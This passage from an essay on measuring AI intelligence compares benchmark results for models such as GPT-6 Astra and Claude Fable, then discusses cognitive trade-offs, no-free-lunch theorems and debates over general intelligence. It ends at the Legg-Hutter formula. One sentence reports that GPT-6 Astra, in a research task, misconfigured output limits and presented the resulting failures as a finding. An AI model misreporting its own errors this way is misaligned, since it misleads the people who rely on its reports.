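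GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are a clear example. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives their scores under the method Epoch AI used before November:

| | General index | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

Astra is ahead overall but behind in software engineering. This fits a longer pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better at software engineering than their general scores suggested. Their shortfall in mathematics may be narrowing, as it was less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

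The gap is larger on work that people grade by hand. Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results against a checklist of what it expects from an employee. Hong reports that in the November round, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

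In October, the index implied a difference that did not appear in the work, whereas in the first case it had missed one. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 65%, although the revised index gives Astra a 99% probability of being the more capable model.

A model that scores 65% may have passed the easier items on the checklist and failed the ones that make the work usable, so the score does not show that it can do 65% of the job. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced one so crowded that it was hard to read. Models generally did better at well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks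 that depended on judgement. Benchmarks tend to favour well-defined tasks because they are easy to grade.

The October round used only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and all came from one organisation. If the gap between two models varied with a standard deviation of 25 points from task to task, an average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, so a 17-point gap would be fairly strong but not conclusive evidence. Epoch AI also removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do, so the remaining tasks are harder than Epoch AI's work as a whole.

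GDPx, another broad test, ranks the models differently. Its 206 tasks cover 11 fields in which its makers expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first but call it bad at software engineering. Astra roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on the index, trails it on Epoch's own work and leads on GDPx, and all three results can be right because each reflects a different mix of tasks.

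The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and people judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Their capability scores are about 162, 158 and 159. Fable 5 ranks first on both measures, but GPT-5.5 has a higher capability score than Opus 4.8 and a lower success rate. That reversal is weak evidence on its own because the two models' margins of error overlap.

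### Ability profiles in place of one score

An alternative to a single number is to publish a profile of a system's abilities. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) argues for profiles that include traits accuracy scores don't show, such as how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy and how easily a user can talk it out of a correct answer. Two models with equal accuracy could differ greatly on both.

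Epoch AI's separate indexes for mathematics and software give a small profile of a model's abilities. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, which means that its mathematics results are what one would expect from a model with a general score of 170, and its software results are what one would expect from one at 164. The gap is easy to misread as showing that GPT-6 Astra is better at mathematics than at software in an absolute sense.

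*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses human abilities as the standard instead. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten abilities based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Only the separate scores show that GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories, which nearly every person does every day.

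The human categories may not suit machines, whose abilities need not divide the way people's do. The categories' advantage is that they come from outside AI, so a category remains even if no current model is good at it.

José Hernández-Orallo's research group used 18 scales to describe what a question demands, such as quantitative reasoning, attention or knowledge of a particular science (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*). A language model rated questions from 63 tasks on each scale, from 0 upwards, following written descriptions of the levels. The researchers then tested 15 models, defining a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time.

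The ratings also show what a benchmark actually tests. For example, a set of civil service examination questions meant to test logical reasoning also required much specialised knowledge. A model could therefore fail a question because it lacked a fact, and this would lower its single score just as poor reasoning would. The researchers could also predict from the profiles whether a model would succeed on new questions, including questions from kinds of task they had not used to build the predictions.

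Adding new models and benchmarks to the Epoch Capabilities Index can change the scores of old models. On demand scales, a question's rating does not depend on which models have attempted it, but it still depends on how people wrote the level descriptions and how a language model applied them. A step from level 2 to level 3 in attention also need not equal the same step in quantitative reasoning. A profile on these scales can show that one model handles more demanding reasoning than another, but it does not show how much extra reasoning would make up for weaker attention.

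## Trade-offs between cognitive abilities

An AI model that is strong in mathematics and weaker in software may simply have had less training in software. But some uneven profiles might be unavoidable, and this possibility leads to an argument against a single scale of intelligence:

1. Some abilities can improve only at the cost of others.
2. Therefore no mind can be the best at all of them.
3. Therefore no single scale can rank all minds.

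The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence, natural or artificial, because the abilities the term covers trade off against one another. Her main example is the conflict between exploring new possibilities and exploiting what one already knows.

The third statement doesn't follow from the second. Suppose a mind has 10 units of some resource to divide between two abilities. It could score 7 and 3, or 3 and 7, and neither profile is better on both. One mind dominates another if it scores at least as high on both abilities and higher on at least one. A mind with 20 units faces the same trade-off and can't score 20 on both, but if it scores 10 and 10, it dominates every 10-unit mind. Minds that divide the same amount of the resource differently can't dominate one another, but a mind with more of it can still dominate them all. It doesn't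 always do so, since a 20-unit mind that scores 17 and 3 is worse at the second ability than a 10-unit mind that scores 3 and 7.

### Speed and accuracy

The most widely studied trade-off is between speed and accuracy. *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition* (Del Giudice and Crespi, 2018) reviews evidence of it in many species and tasks. Foraging animals, for example, often search more slowly and carefully when they notice signs of a predator.

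The drift-diffusion model explains why this happens. Someone has to decide whether a cloud of flickering dots is moving left or right. Each moment brings a little noisy evidence, which the person adds to a running total. The total starts midway between two boundaries, one for each answer, and the person answers when it reaches either of them. The drift v is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the correct answer, and the threshold a is the distance between the boundaries. With the noise set at 1,

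accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−va))

mean decision time = (a / 2v) · tanh(va/2)

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as va increases.

| Drift v | Threshold a | Accuracy | Mean decision time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 4 | 98.2% | 1.93 |
| 2 | 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1 | 88.1% | 0.19 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 at a drift of 1 makes decisions more accurate but slower. Raising the drift to 2 and leaving the threshold at 2 makes them both faster and more accurate. A person with the higher drift still faces a trade-off, since lowering the threshold to 1 makes decisions faster but less accurate. But this person needs only a quarter of the time that a person with a drift of 1 needs to reach the same accuracy. This is because accuracy depends only on the product of drift and threshold, va, and decision time is proportional to 1/v² when that product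 is fixed.

The threshold is therefore a setting, while the drift is closer to what people mean by ability. Ranking two people with the same drift but different thresholds requires deciding how to weigh speed against accuracy. If their drifts differ, they can be ranked on this task without that decision, provided that each can choose a threshold.

### Exploration, plasticity and memory for detail

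Exploration takes time that one could spend on the best option already known. Suppose a forager who spends t minutes at a bush collects a share 1 − e^(−0.6t) of its berries, and the walk to the next bush takes five minutes. Leaving after one minute yields 7.5% of a bush's berries per minute, including the walk, leaving after three yields 10.4%, and leaving after ten yields 6.7%. More persistence is better only up to a point, so a mind needs the ability to judge when to leave rather than unlimited persistence.

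Gopnik suggests that humans deal with this conflict by exploring in childhood and exploiting as adults. In experiments she ran with colleagues, preschool children were more likely than adults to work out that a machine lit up only when certain blocks were on it together. Adults tended to assume that each block worked or failed by itself, which is usually sensible. *Developmental Dyslexia* (2022) instead proposes a division between people, with dyslexic people specialising in exploration. This is much more speculative, because a trade-off could exist without evolution having produced people who specialise in either exploring or exploiting.

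Stability conflicts with plasticity, the capacity to change in response to new information. Del Giudice and Crespi imagine two military systems that identify aircraft from pictures. One matches every picture to a fixed list, while the other can add new aircraft but must then determine whether an unfamiliar picture shows a new aircraft or a known one from an odd angle. In artificial neural networks, training on a new task can overwrite what the network learned for an old one. Developers of language models mostly avoid this by fixing a model's parameters before releasing it, which is one reason GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories.

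Remembering details can also get in the way of generalising. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria described Shereshevskii, a man whose memory seemed to have no limit, but who had trouble recognising faces because every change of expression made them look different. This is only one case, but there is also a more general, statistical reason to expect the conflict. A learner that fits every detail of its data also fits the noise. Averaging over the details reduces this problem, but it misses real differences.

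Suppose a commuter wants to predict how late a bus will be on each weekday. The true average delays differ between weekdays with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and random traffic adds noise with a standard deviation of 6 minutes. After two weeks, with two observations for each day, averaging each day separately gives a typical error of √(36/2), or 4.2 minutes. A single average of all ten observations gives √(36/10 + 4), or 2.8 minutes. After 40 weeks, the separate averages are better, with a typical error of 0.9 minutes compared with 2.0 for the single average. So the commuter should ignore the weekday until there is enough data to estimate each day separately. More data makes the trade-off between capturing weekday differences and averaging out noise much less severe, but doesn't remove it.

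### Budgets, designs and noise

Trade-offs matter differently to the argument depending on whether they come from a fixed budget, from one design or from the task itself.

Many trade-offs in the human mind arise because the brain's energy use and size are limited. The brain uses about 20% of an adult's resting energy, and a larger one would need more food and make birth more dangerous. These limits help explain why natural selection has not already made the small genetic changes that can improve memory in mice, as it probably would have if better memory had no drawbacks. London taxi drivers may show such a drawback. In a comparison cited by Del Giudice and Crespi, the rear part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, was larger in taxi drivers than in bus drivers, who follow fixed routes. But the front part was smaller, and the taxi drivers were worse at learning new spatial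 information. These constraints apply to animals that have to be born and fed. Computer memory also costs money and uses energy, but a computer's builders can add more without removing anything.

Designing a neural network can involve a trade-off between learning tasks quickly and doing them at the same time. Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues study this trade-off in networks that learn several tasks. If two tasks share an internal representation, learning one helps the network learn the other, but it can't do both at once without interference. With separate representations, the network can do both at once but has to learn each from scratch. Similarly, a person who sees the word RED in green ink has difficulty reading the word aloud and naming the colour at the same time, because both tasks use the voice. In mathematical models, even modest sharing severely limits how many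 tasks a network can do at once, and making the network larger helps surprisingly little. Running two copies of the network, with one task each, avoids the interference. Companies already run many copies of a language model in parallel, so this trade-off limits a single copy more than the whole system.

The organisation of the human brain may impose a similar trade-off. *Segregation, integration, and balance of large-scale resting brain networks* (2021) found that people whose brain networks were more separate from one another tended to have higher processing speed and more acquired knowledge. People with more integrated networks tended to have better general ability, and those with a balance of the two tended to have the best memory. A brain's networks can't be highly separate and highly integrated at the same time. But the study compared different people, so it doesn't show that changing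 a person's brain would improve one ability and harm another.

Some design trade-offs are exact. Del Giudice and Crespi explain that when a controller only corrects errors after they occur, every gain in stability against slow disturbances brings an equal loss against fast ones. For example, a thermostat that reacts strongly enough to cancel the slow temperature change between day and night will amplify fast changes, such as those from another heater that someone switches on and off every few minutes. A thermostat that received advance warning about the other heater could do better, because it would no longer rely only on correcting past errors.

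Noise in the signal itself creates a trade-off between speed and accuracy for any system. A better eye or a larger brain can raise the drift v in the dots task, but only until the system extracts all the evidence that the dots provide. Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for a choice between two possibilities, no method that is at least as accurate as accumulating evidence up to a threshold can use fewer observations on average. Even a perfect observer would therefore face the trade-off. This is a reason to think that performance on the task has a maximum, since nobody could be faster than the perfect observer at any chosen level of accuracy. It is not a reason to think that observers can't be ranked.

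Exploration also involves a trade-off for any system, because each time it tries an unknown option it gives up a chance to use the best option it knows. A more intelligent forager might learn more from each bush and so need to explore less, but it could rarely avoid exploring altogether.

### Chimpanzee memory and human language

The most famous proposed trade-off between species comes from a memory test. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes six chimpanzees who had learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in ascending order. The researchers then briefly showed five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, before covering them with white squares. The chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Guessing would succeed about once in 120 attempts.

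The numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, the shortest being about the length of one eye movement. Ayumu, a young chimpanzee, got about 79% of trials right, with no reliable decline at shorter times. Nine university students and Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse as the time fell, and got only 20–40% of trials right at 210 milliseconds.

Matsuzawa was speculating about an evolutionary trade-off between this kind of memory and language when Live Science reported the result in *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*. He sets out the full theory in *Primate Memory*. The common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees may have been able to take in a whole scene at a glance, as Ayumu does. In his account, humans lost this ability and gained language. For example, a chimpanzee who sees an animal in the forest remembers its brown back, black legs and white spot, while a human calls it an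 antelope and can tell others about it.

The comparison was uneven, however. Each chimpanzee in the final test completed 500 trials and each student only 50, and the chimpanzees had practised similar tasks for years. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave two people extensive practice, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy on five numerals.

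Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, turned the test into an online game that about 170 people played. Of these, 66 came within 5% of Ayumu's score on five numerals at 210 milliseconds or less. This overstates how common the skill is, because the researchers picked out the players with high scores, half of all players completed 24 trials or fewer, and the game always used the numerals from 1 upwards, which made it easier. Nine numerals were much harder, and the best player got only 18% of 174 trials right at 210 milliseconds, while other reports put chimpanzees at about 80% with eight numerals. Matsuzawa likewise replies that no human, however practised, has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy when nine numerals disappear at the first touch.

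Ayumu may therefore have an unusual ability, but that doesn't establish a trade-off with language. Such a trade-off might arise because humans can't help thinking about what a numeral means, which takes up memory. If so, people should do better with meaningless symbols. Roberts and Quillinan tried arbitrary shapes, colours and arrows, and players got about 10% fewer symbols right per trial than with numerals. The players were less familiar with these symbols, so the result doesn't rule out the idea, but it doesn't support it either.

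The test also covers only a small part of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed a wider range of experiments and concluded that chimpanzees can hold two items, give or take one, compared with about seven in humans. They judged chimpanzees' working memory to be similar to that of children aged four or five. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes a search task in which the best chimpanzees remembered at least four items, about as many as seven-year-olds. Neither estimate suggests that humans gave up a generally better working memory.

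Even if our ancestors lost Ayumu's skill as they gained language, the limits of the primate brain could explain the loss. An ordinary computer can store nine numerals and their positions perfectly while it runs a language model, so the two abilities do not conflict for minds in general.

### Positive correlations in spite of trade-offs

Abilities could compete for resources even though people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. People with bigger houses also tend to have more expensive cars, although nobody can spend the same money on both. Incomes differ so much that they hide the trade-off. Similarly, if two people do the dots task with a threshold of 2, but one has a drift of 1 and the other a drift of 2, the one with the higher drift is both faster and more accurate. Each of them would still lose accuracy by hurrying.

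Del Giudice and Crespi use this idea to explain why people with higher IQs tend to use less energy in the brain on easy tasks, even though more accurate signals between neurons take more energy. These people's nerve fibres may be better insulated, which makes signals clearer and reduces the energy needed to send them. The trade-off between accuracy and energy still exists within each brain.

The positive manifold is compatible with trade-offs between cognitive abilities. These trade-offs should be easiest to see among people or systems with similar resources. This might be why correlations between mental tests are weaker at high ability, a pattern Del Giudice and Crespi mention as a possible sign of specialisation.

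Similarly, recent AI models' scores on most benchmarks have risen together, but GPT-6 Astra is relatively strong in mathematics and Claude models in software engineering. This difference doesn't look like an unavoidable trade-off, since Claude's shortfall in mathematics seems to have narrowed. Comparing finished products from different companies can't show whether extra training in one subject lowers scores in the other when the developer keeps everything else the same, which would be evidence of a trade-off.

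### Holding both settings and switching

A larger system can sometimes avoid a trade-off by containing two subsystems and choosing between them. Mammals have a quick, inaccurate circuit that triggers fear of a possible predator, and a slower, more accurate one that examines the evidence. The brain also seems to combine two ways of learning. One is to repeat actions that have worked before, which is fast but inflexible. The other is to build a model of the world, which takes more computation but lets the animal adjust its behaviour as soon as it learns that something has changed.

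Switching also has drawbacks. The system needs room for both subsystems and a way to choose between them, and the choice can be wrong. Del Giudice and Crespi cite mathematical models in which even the best possible design has conflicts between its parts if computing resources are limited.

AI companies ran into these trade-offs in 2025. In April, the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released models that could answer immediately or reason at length first. In July, the team went back to training a separate model for each mode because it expected better quality from both. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August, used a router to send each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The router broke down for part of the launch day, and Altman said that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. Both companies could still offer quick answers and careful ones, but Alibaba avoided the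 trade-off within one set of parameters by training two.

Switching between settings therefore deals with many of the trade-offs that come from budgets and designs, though it has drawbacks. It works best when the system can recognize which setting a task needs, such as a careful one for multiplying two large numbers exactly or a fast one for catching a falling vase.

Being able to switch between strategies doesn't help when two situations look the same but call for different actions. Suppose all the brown mushrooms in one forest are edible, but some in another are deadly and look identical. A bold forager eats better in the first forest, and a cautious one lives longer in the second. However large it is, a mind that can be either bold or cautious can't know which to be until it has evidence about which forest it is in. Whichever it chooses, the opposite choice would be better in one of the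 forests. Which strategy does better on average depends on how common each forest is.

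## No-free-lunch theorems and the idea of general ability

Suppose every conceivable forest in the brown mushroom example were equally common, including forests where the poisonous mushrooms follow no pattern. Then no way of judging an untried mushroom would be better on average than any other. A no-free-lunch theorem is a proof that all learning or search methods do equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems. Some AI researchers have concluded from such theorems that general intelligence does not exist.

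### The theorems and a proof for three cases

A forager finds three kinds of mushroom, A, B and C. Each is either edible (0) or poisonous (1), so there are eight possible labelings. The forager learns the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C.

| Labels of A and B | Labelings that fit | Prediction for C if the forager copies B | Prediction for C if the forager reverses B |
|---|---|---|---|
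| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 1 | 0 |

In each row, two labelings fit what the forager has seen, and they disagree about C. Any prediction is right for one of them and wrong for the other, so every forager is right for four of the eight labelings. A cleverer rule can't help, because when all eight labelings count equally, the labels of A and B carry no information about C.

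Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a no-free-lunch theorem for any finite number of cases and labels. If every way of assigning L possible labels to the cases counts equally, every learner gets an average of (L − 1)/L of the unseen cases wrong. Under that assumption, a program that reads handwritten digits would misread an average of 90% of the images it had not seen.

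David Wolpert proved the first theorems of this kind. Wolpert (1996), *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two learning methods, there are "as many" problems that favour the first as favour the second. "As many" takes the size of each win into account, so one method can win by 50 points on a single problem and lose by half a point on 100 others. The result requires a suitable scoring rule, such as one point for each error, and it counts only errors on cases outside the training data, because a method that stores its training examples would beat one that doesn't on those examples.

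The theorem rules out dominance over the set of all possible problems, because a dominant learner would have a higher average.

One of Wolpert's examples is cross-validation, in which a researcher holds back part of the data, tests several methods on it and picks the one that predicts it best. Picking the method that predicts it worst does just as well on average over all possible problems.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search, where the task is to find a good option. Imagine three boxes, each of which may or may not contain a prize, with all eight arrangements equally likely. The first box a searcher opens contains a prize in four arrangements. In two of the remaining four, the second box does. Every searcher therefore finds a prize within two openings in six arrangements out of eight, whatever rule determines which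 box to open next. In general,

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) is the same for every search method a,

where f is a problem, m is the number of options tried and d is the list of values found. The theorem assumes that the numbers of options and values are finite, as they are on any digital computer. It counts only options that the method has not tried before, and it ignores computing time. Under these conditions, a method that always moves uphill is no better at finding the highest point than one that always moves downhill.

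The tie between methods can hold even for a set that leaves out some possible problems. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that it holds for a set of equally likely problems exactly when the set contains every reshuffling of each problem's values. If the set includes a map of the Alps, for example, it must also include every map made by rearranging the same heights among the same points. Igel and Toussaint think the problems people face in practice are unlikely to form such a set.

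### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

The AI researcher François Chollet used the theorem in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky quotes much of the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet's argument has three steps:

1. No problem-solver can beat chance across all possible problems.
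2. A general intelligence would have to do so.
3. Therefore no general intelligence exists, and every intelligence is specialised for some problem or environment.

The first statement is true if "across all possible problems" means an even average. The second sets a standard that almost nobody who speaks of general intelligence has in mind, because almost all the problems in an even average have no pattern. For example, there are 2^100 ways to label 100 kinds of mushroom as edible or poisonous. Fewer than 2^80 computer programs are shorter than 80 bits, so programs that short can produce fewer than one in a million of these labelings. Most of the rest look like coin tosses, and failing to predict coin tosses doesn't show a lack of intelligence.

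The same standard would rule out specialised intelligence too. The best Go program does no better than a player who moves at random if their results are averaged over every possible rule for deciding which final positions win. Chollet still counts the program as intelligent at Go, because he judges it by the actual rules of Go. If it is fair to consider only the problems in one game, it is also fair to consider a far wider but still limited range, such as all problems that have a pattern.

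Chollet's essay also contains an argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. He observes that every intelligent system we know is specialised, and writes that "the intelligence of a human is specialized in the problem of being human", just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. He doubts that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would learn to use eight limbs or survive more than a few days.

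Yudkowsky answers that the problem of being human is much more general than the problem of being an octopus, which is why humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't. Natural selection did not prepare humans for the Moon, but learning from experience works there as it does on Earth. He accepts that the parts of the human brain that control movement may be too specialised to control an octopus's body, but he expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learn to fly aircraft.

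Chollet holds that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation rather than in individual brains, and the Moon landings did take hundreds of thousands of people and centuries of accumulated science. He may be right, but that would make civilisation the general problem-solver rather than show that general problem-solving is impossible.

### Learning in a world with patterns

Lattimore and Hutter point out that if all possible sequences of sky colours were equally likely, 1,000 years of blue skies would give no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow. They propose giving simpler problems more weight. In the mushroom example, this could mean giving the labelings 000 and 111 a probability of 1/4 each and the other six 1/12 each. A forager who copies B's label would then be right two-thirds of the time, and one who reverses it one-third of the time.

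Lattimore and Hutter weight each possible labeling by the programs that produce it, and each extra bit of length halves a program's contribution. They prove that some learner then gets fewer than half of the unseen cases wrong, but they call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage could be tiny.

A stronger result holds for a learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with its examples. If the true rule takes K bits to describe and the learner has seen m examples, its error rate is at most roughly 2K/m, provided the examples are a small random share of a large and easily described set of cases. With a 1,000-bit rule and 100,000 examples, the bound is about 2%. The choice of examples matters. Suppose the cases are the 16 four-digit binary strings and the rule is that the label equals the first digit. A learner that sees only the eight strings starting with 0 will probably conclude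 that every label is 0 and get the other eight wrong. No computer can run this learner exactly, because no program can always find the shortest description, but ordinary data compression can approximate it.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that Lattimore and Hutter merely assume that simple problems are more likely, which is consistent with his theorems. He never claimed that all real problems are equally likely. He argues that uneven weights do not by themselves favour any particular method, since they could favour surprises as easily as repetition. Averaged over all possible weightings, all methods again perform equally well. Even the preference for cross-validation over its opposite rests on an assumption about the world that, according to Wolpert, nobody has formalised.

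This is a modern form of David Hume's problem of induction, which is that logic alone doesn't show that the future will resemble the past. But it doesn't support Chollet's conclusion. Anyone who says that an octopus is well fitted to the sea assumes that the sea will keep behaving much as it has, and so can't reject that assumption for a more general learner.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) present evidence against the idea that each field has its own kind of pattern and needs its own kind of learner. They trained neural networks designed to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels in images on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. Each column of a table became one pixel, so neighbouring pixels had no special relationship. The networks still predicted well, and their bias towards simple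 rules was almost enough to explain why.

Language models have a similar bias toward simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, number sequences produced by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from i × (i + 2). The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula got longer. Even untrained GPT-2 models, whose parameters were random, produced simple binary sequences far more often than complex ones.

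*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* shows how this fits with the theorem. The 2023 paper considers all 2^128 rules that assign 0 or 1 to each string of seven binary digits. Averaged over all these rules, a neural network's accuracy on unseen strings is 50%, as any learner's must be, but the network does better than chance on the simpler rules.

These results show that a learner built for one field can work in very different ones, which would be surprising if every field needed its own learner. They don't establish that all real problems share the same patterns, because the datasets are not a fair sample of the world's problems. Researchers mostly publish datasets that somebody expects a program to learn.

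### Generalists and specialists

Yudkowsky uses coin-flipping to show how one predictor can be more general than another. One predictor always assigns heads a 73% chance. Another follows Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. The table shows each predictor's approximate total penalty for 1,000 flips under the logarithmic rule, using base-2 logarithms, where lower is better.

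| Predictor | Fair coin | Coin with 73% heads | HTT repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always 73% heads | 1,171 | 841 | 1,411 |
| Laplace's rule | 1,004 | 846 | 924 |

The specialist wins on its own coin, but only by about 5 points, because Laplace's rule soon gives a good estimate of how often heads comes up. The specialist does much worse on the other two sequences. Laplace's rule treats the repeating sequence as a coin that lands heads a third of the time, whereas a person would soon notice the pattern and predict almost every flip. MIRI's reply informally ranks these predictors, from the 73% rule through Laplace's rule and humans to Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that considers every computable pattern and that no computer can run.

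Laplace's rule loses only about 4 points on the fair coin, where there is nothing to learn, so generality is a small disadvantage in this example. The disadvantage would be larger if survival depended on the first few flips, because a specialist doesn't need time to learn.

The dispute resumed in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people think of themselves as general, but "it's simply an illusion". His main example was chess, which humans play badly compared with computers because humans can't hold enough possible continuations in memory. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called this "just plain incorrect" and accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal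 intelligence.

Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests. But he described human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program. In his view, such a system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

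Neither argument settles the matter. A laptop with unlimited storage could also run any program, but that wouldn't make it generally intelligent, because running a program is different from finding the right one. LeCun's chess example shows that humans are far from the best possible players, but a person can have general ability without being the best at anything. Most people can learn to play chess, cook and drive, though a specialised machine may do each of these better.

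LeCun and his co-authors develop his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They reply to Hassabis that a brain with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, but like Chollet's argument, it counts patternless problems equally with the rest, which would make every possible machine narrow.

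Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy can't be good at infinitely many tasks, because the energy available for each task would approach zero. But the energy can be divided unequally. If a system uses half of it on one task, a quarter on the next, an eighth on the next and so on, every task gets some, though most get very little. More importantly, the energy used to learn one skill can help with many tasks. Someone who learns to read doesn't have to learn again for each new book. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, but warn that it can hurt when the tasks compete for the same capacity.

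Their best example of specialisation is AlphaFold, DeepMind's AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a system that could also fold laundry would match it without a part specialised for proteins. They may well be right, but a system with many specialised parts can still be general as a whole, as a hospital is.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence in place of artificial general intelligence. A system with it could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure progress towards it by how fast a system acquires new skills. A system that met this definition would be far more general than any human, so their disagreement with Hassabis is partly about the word "general".

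The no-free-lunch theorem also applies when we measure how fast a system learns instead of how well it performs. No learner improves faster than another on unseen cases when results are averaged evenly over all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this by considering only tasks that have "utility", but they leave the definition of utility to others. Two people who disagree about which tasks are useful could therefore disagree about which of two systems is more adaptable.

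### Generality relative to a range of problems

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines an agent as general only relative to a set of tasks, the probability of meeting each one, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources. He proves that the same agent can qualify as general under one set of probabilities and fail under another. His proof puts all the probability first on a task the agent does well, then on one it does badly.

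He also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can destroy an agent's generality, but his proof requires moving a larger share of the probability than the failure rate the definition allows. If an agent succeeds at every task in the original mix and the definition allows it to fail 5% of the time, changing 5% of the mix can't push it below the required success rate. An agent that already fails 4.9% of the time could lose its status after a very small change, but any definition with a cutoff has borderline cases like this.

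Majumdar also proves that an agent's lowest average score, over all possible task probabilities, equals its score on its worst task. An agent that scores 90, 80 and 10 on three tasks averages 10 if only the third task ever occurs. So no agent with a serious weakness does well under every set of probabilities. But one agent can still have a higher average than another under all of them. An agent that scores 95, 85 and 20 always averages more than the first, because it scores higher on each task.

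Generality is thus relative to a range of problems, and the no-free-lunch theorems prove that the range can't include all possible problems weighted equally. But it can extend well beyond one game or one species' way of life, to all problems that depend on the regularities of the world. These regularities hold on the Moon as well as in the sea, and include many that no human has discovered. Within that range, one learner can be more general than another, or even dominate it. But if two learners are good at finding different kinds of pattern, ranking them requires deciding how much each kind of problem counts.

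## Intelligence as average success across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposed a rule for how much each kind of problem counts in measuring intelligence. The rule covers every agent and every computable environment, and it is the strongest formal case for treating intelligence as a single number.

### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter began with informal definitions of human intelligence and distilled them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version, the Legg-Hutter score, is the weighted sum introduced earlier with the weights filled in:

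Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ^π

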